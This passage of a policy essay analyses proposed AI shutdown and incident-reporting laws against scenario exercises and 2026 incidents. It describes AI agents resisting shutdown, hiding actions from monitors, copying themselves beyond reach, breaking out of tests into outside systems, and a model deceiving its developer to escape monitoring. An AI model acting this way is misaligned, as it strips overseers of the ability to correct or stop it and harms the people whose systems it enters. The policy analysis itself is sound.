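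- it concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Any action the department orders has to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. When CISA writes the rules, it must consider milder steps than a shutdown, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving hospitals and other dependent users to a backup. The company has to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (technical records of how it ran), warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force during the review, and the request counts as denied if the department doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying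 an order could cost $20 million a day, which over 25 days would equal the minimum qualifying revenue of $500 million.

### Three crises against the text

The bill barely covers the open-weight version of RAND's Viral Uplift story. A developer that publishes a model for download isn't obviously offering it through a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and may earn far less than $500 million from a model it gives away. A cloud company that runs the same model for customers might qualify as a covered company, and the department could then order it to suspend the user. If the scientists ran the model on their own machine, the department would have no covered company to order.

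It is also doubtful that the outbreak would count as a covered incident. The trigger for deaths concerns conduct "unintended by a developer or operator". If scientists ask a model to design a virus and it does, the operator intended that conduct, but the developer may not have. A court would have to decide whether it is enough that only one of them did not intend it. CISA must consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions, so it could try to cover open-weight developers. But no definition would let a developer switch off 40,000 downloaded copies. For this crisis, legislators would do better to start with DNA order screening and disease surveillance.

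The bill best fits the case of an agent that resists shutdown. If the hospital agent interferes with an instruction to stop, the department can act even if nobody has died. It consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then orders the AI company to stop the agent everywhere. The order works as long as the agent runs on the company's own computers, but fails if the agent has copied itself elsewhere, as in the second turn of Robot Insurgency.

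The agent built on Linnet, the chatbot in the moral-standing exercise, is a harder case. A technical fault, not sabotage, kept the stop order from reaching two sites, and two patients had died rather than ten. The department would have to rely on the loss-of-control clause, which probably applies because the agent was following a cost target that its operator never meant to cover emergency supplies. But that clause sets no minimum level of harm. A shopping assistant that pursues a discount nobody asked for arguably has an unintended goal too, and its maker would have to report it. Proportionality would limit what the department could order in such a case, but CISA might still have to read thousands of reports.

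The Hugging Face break-in began during a test, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The bill's triggers exclude testing. Anadolu Agency concluded that the incident wouldn't necessarily have activated the law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt. Government lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't limit to controlled environments. The drafters could resolve this by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers outside the test.

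**A campaign against deletion.** The bill gives the government no say in the first turn of the Linnet exercise. A company's plan to retire a popular chatbot isn't a covered incident, even with 1.2 million signatures against it. The bill wouldn't prevent the company from deleting the weights the same day.

This changes once the department issues an order over the diverted medicines. The company then has to preserve the weights, so it could no longer offer to delete Linnet as a quick solution. Eastland's demand that it destroy every copy within 24 hours would conflict with a federal duty, which in the United States would ordinarily prevail. The justice minister would then have a stronger answer to the two states than the exercise otherwise provides. The petitioners would win a reprieve, but without a ruling on Linnet's moral standing, because the weights would be preserved for forensic purposes.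 The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the aim of the records is to learn from failures.

The bill doesn't specify when a company may stop preserving weights, or whether "telemetry" includes users' conversations. The judge in the exercise would want to know both by 14:00.

### Other ways to order a shutdown

Two other proposals would let the authorities step in earlier, before anyone is hurt. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The other is a set of recommendations that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, presented on 18 November.

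| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Department of Homeland Security, through CISA | Secretary of commerce | State officials |
| When | After a covered incident | When a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
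| What the order can do | Limit or shut down a commercial system | Suspend or restrict development | Halt a model |
| Status in early December 2026 | In the House Homeland Security Committee | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee, while Trahan rewrites it | Not binding; the legislature would have to act |

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the FRONTIER Act's power, which extends to development. Officials could therefore apply it to an unreleased model during testing, which is when the known break-ins of 2026 began, but they would have to call the risk catastrophic. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that companies would also have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review.

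Much of the fight over the bill is about whether states may add their own duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. As introduced, the bill would stop them. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan now wants a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws alone, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't signed on to the changes. Lieu would also reject a federal law that capped what states may do.

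California's 85-page plan has the more careful shutdown clause. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger passes. The order would take effect at once, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate, draw lessons and update its safety guidance, in effect a compulsory after-action report. Large developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). FEMA would class that demonstration as a drill, and it would have exposed the fault that left two copies of Linnet's agent running.

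None of this was law in early December. The House bills lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first. Lieu has called for a vote before then, and he joins the House leadership in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Donald Trump would still have to sign a bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. California legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them.

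### Who has to report what

Legislators have gone further with reporting duties, which are less burdensome and don't take a system away from anyone. In June 2025, an expert group convened by California Governor Newsom called for developers to report AI incidents, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. California made this a legal duty the same year through SB 53.

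| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Mainly incidents with deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Applies since August 2025 |
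| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered incidents | 15 days | Bill |
| California's recommendations | A wider range, including loss of control | 48 hours | Proposal |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that campaigners want a lower threshold, so that the law covers incidents like the summer's hackings. A tabletop exercise in 2025 could have revealed this weakness with a single case in which an agent breaks into a government website and nobody gets hurt.

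The Medicare intrusion was such a case, and OpenAI waited 29 days before it told Australia. Under a 48-hour rule that covers loss of control, the company would report to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the victim. SB 53 allows that office and the attorney general to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, according to the California Legislature. The list doesn't include foreign governments. The public records law doesn't apply to the reports, so an Australian journalist couldn't have used it to request a copy. California could add a duty to warn the owner of any system that an agent has entered.

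SB 53 also requires large developers to send the emergency office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Because these summaries cover models the public hasn't seen yet, they could help officials choose scenarios.

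### Objections to legislating from scenarios

Scenario writers have a good deal of influence over the laws that follow. If a story opens with agents in every power grid, players will ask for a way to shut down agents, and a legislator who hears about the request may never learn that another story would have led players to ask for better hospital backups. The Kill Switch Act suggests that this danger exists even without an exercise. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The sponsors cited the break-in when they introduced the bill ten days later, yet the draft already contained an exclusion for testing that might have put the break-in outside the bill's scope. They appear to have pictured a commercial product going wrong in use, whereas the best-known incident of the year involved agents in a test.

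Adding scenarios is better than avoiding exercises, because legislators who avoid them still have a scenario in mind but never test it. A bill's sponsor could check the draft against ten short cases, some of them real, and publish which ones it covers. Findings about existing law also depend much less on the details of the scenario. For example, whether a minister may legally disconnect a private hospital does not depend on what the AI agent in the exercise was doing.

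Laws written in fear may also go too far. The American government went too far even without a new law when its order against foreign users shut everyone out of two Anthropic models. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past one model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Export controls were too broad for that problem. A narrower power, passed at a calmer time, might have let the government restrict only the risky capability.

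That argument supports a well-drafted law, but the Kill Switch Act isn't one yet, because it sets no standard of proof and no expiry date for orders. In the week that Newsom presented his plan, Americans were already alarmed by failures at Microsoft, several banks and airlines, and the air traffic system. L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress these were separate outages linked to maintenance and technical changes, but that members of both parties were sceptical. Officials with a shutdown power would have come under heavy pressure to use it that week. California's requirement of "compelling evidence" would help them resist, and so would making orders lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge renews them. An exercise on either draft should include a run with an ordinary technical cause, such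 as the two faulty routers that the transportation secretary blamed for the closure of American airspace.

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were also privately planning for the political revolt that would follow an AI catastrophe. They saw no chance of regulation at the time but wanted to shape the laws that Washington would turn to afterwards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a repost of the article. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

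A company may reasonably prepare for a crisis and tell legislators what it thinks. It also has information they need, such as whether it can stop a model in one hospital without stopping it everywhere. But after a disaster Congress may have only a few days to act, and whoever has a finished draft will have a large advantage. Public bodies can reduce that advantage by writing their own drafts beforehand, testing them in exercises with the companies present, and publishing them with the objections attached. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House would be a natural group to hold these drafts, because it plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems fail.

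Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. An exercise organiser who needs OpenAI to take part next year has a similar reason to leave out an awkward inject. California's experts suggest that officials, rather than companies, could assign auditors to evaluations. A government could do the equivalent for exercises by paying for them, choosing the scenario and deciding which companies to invite.
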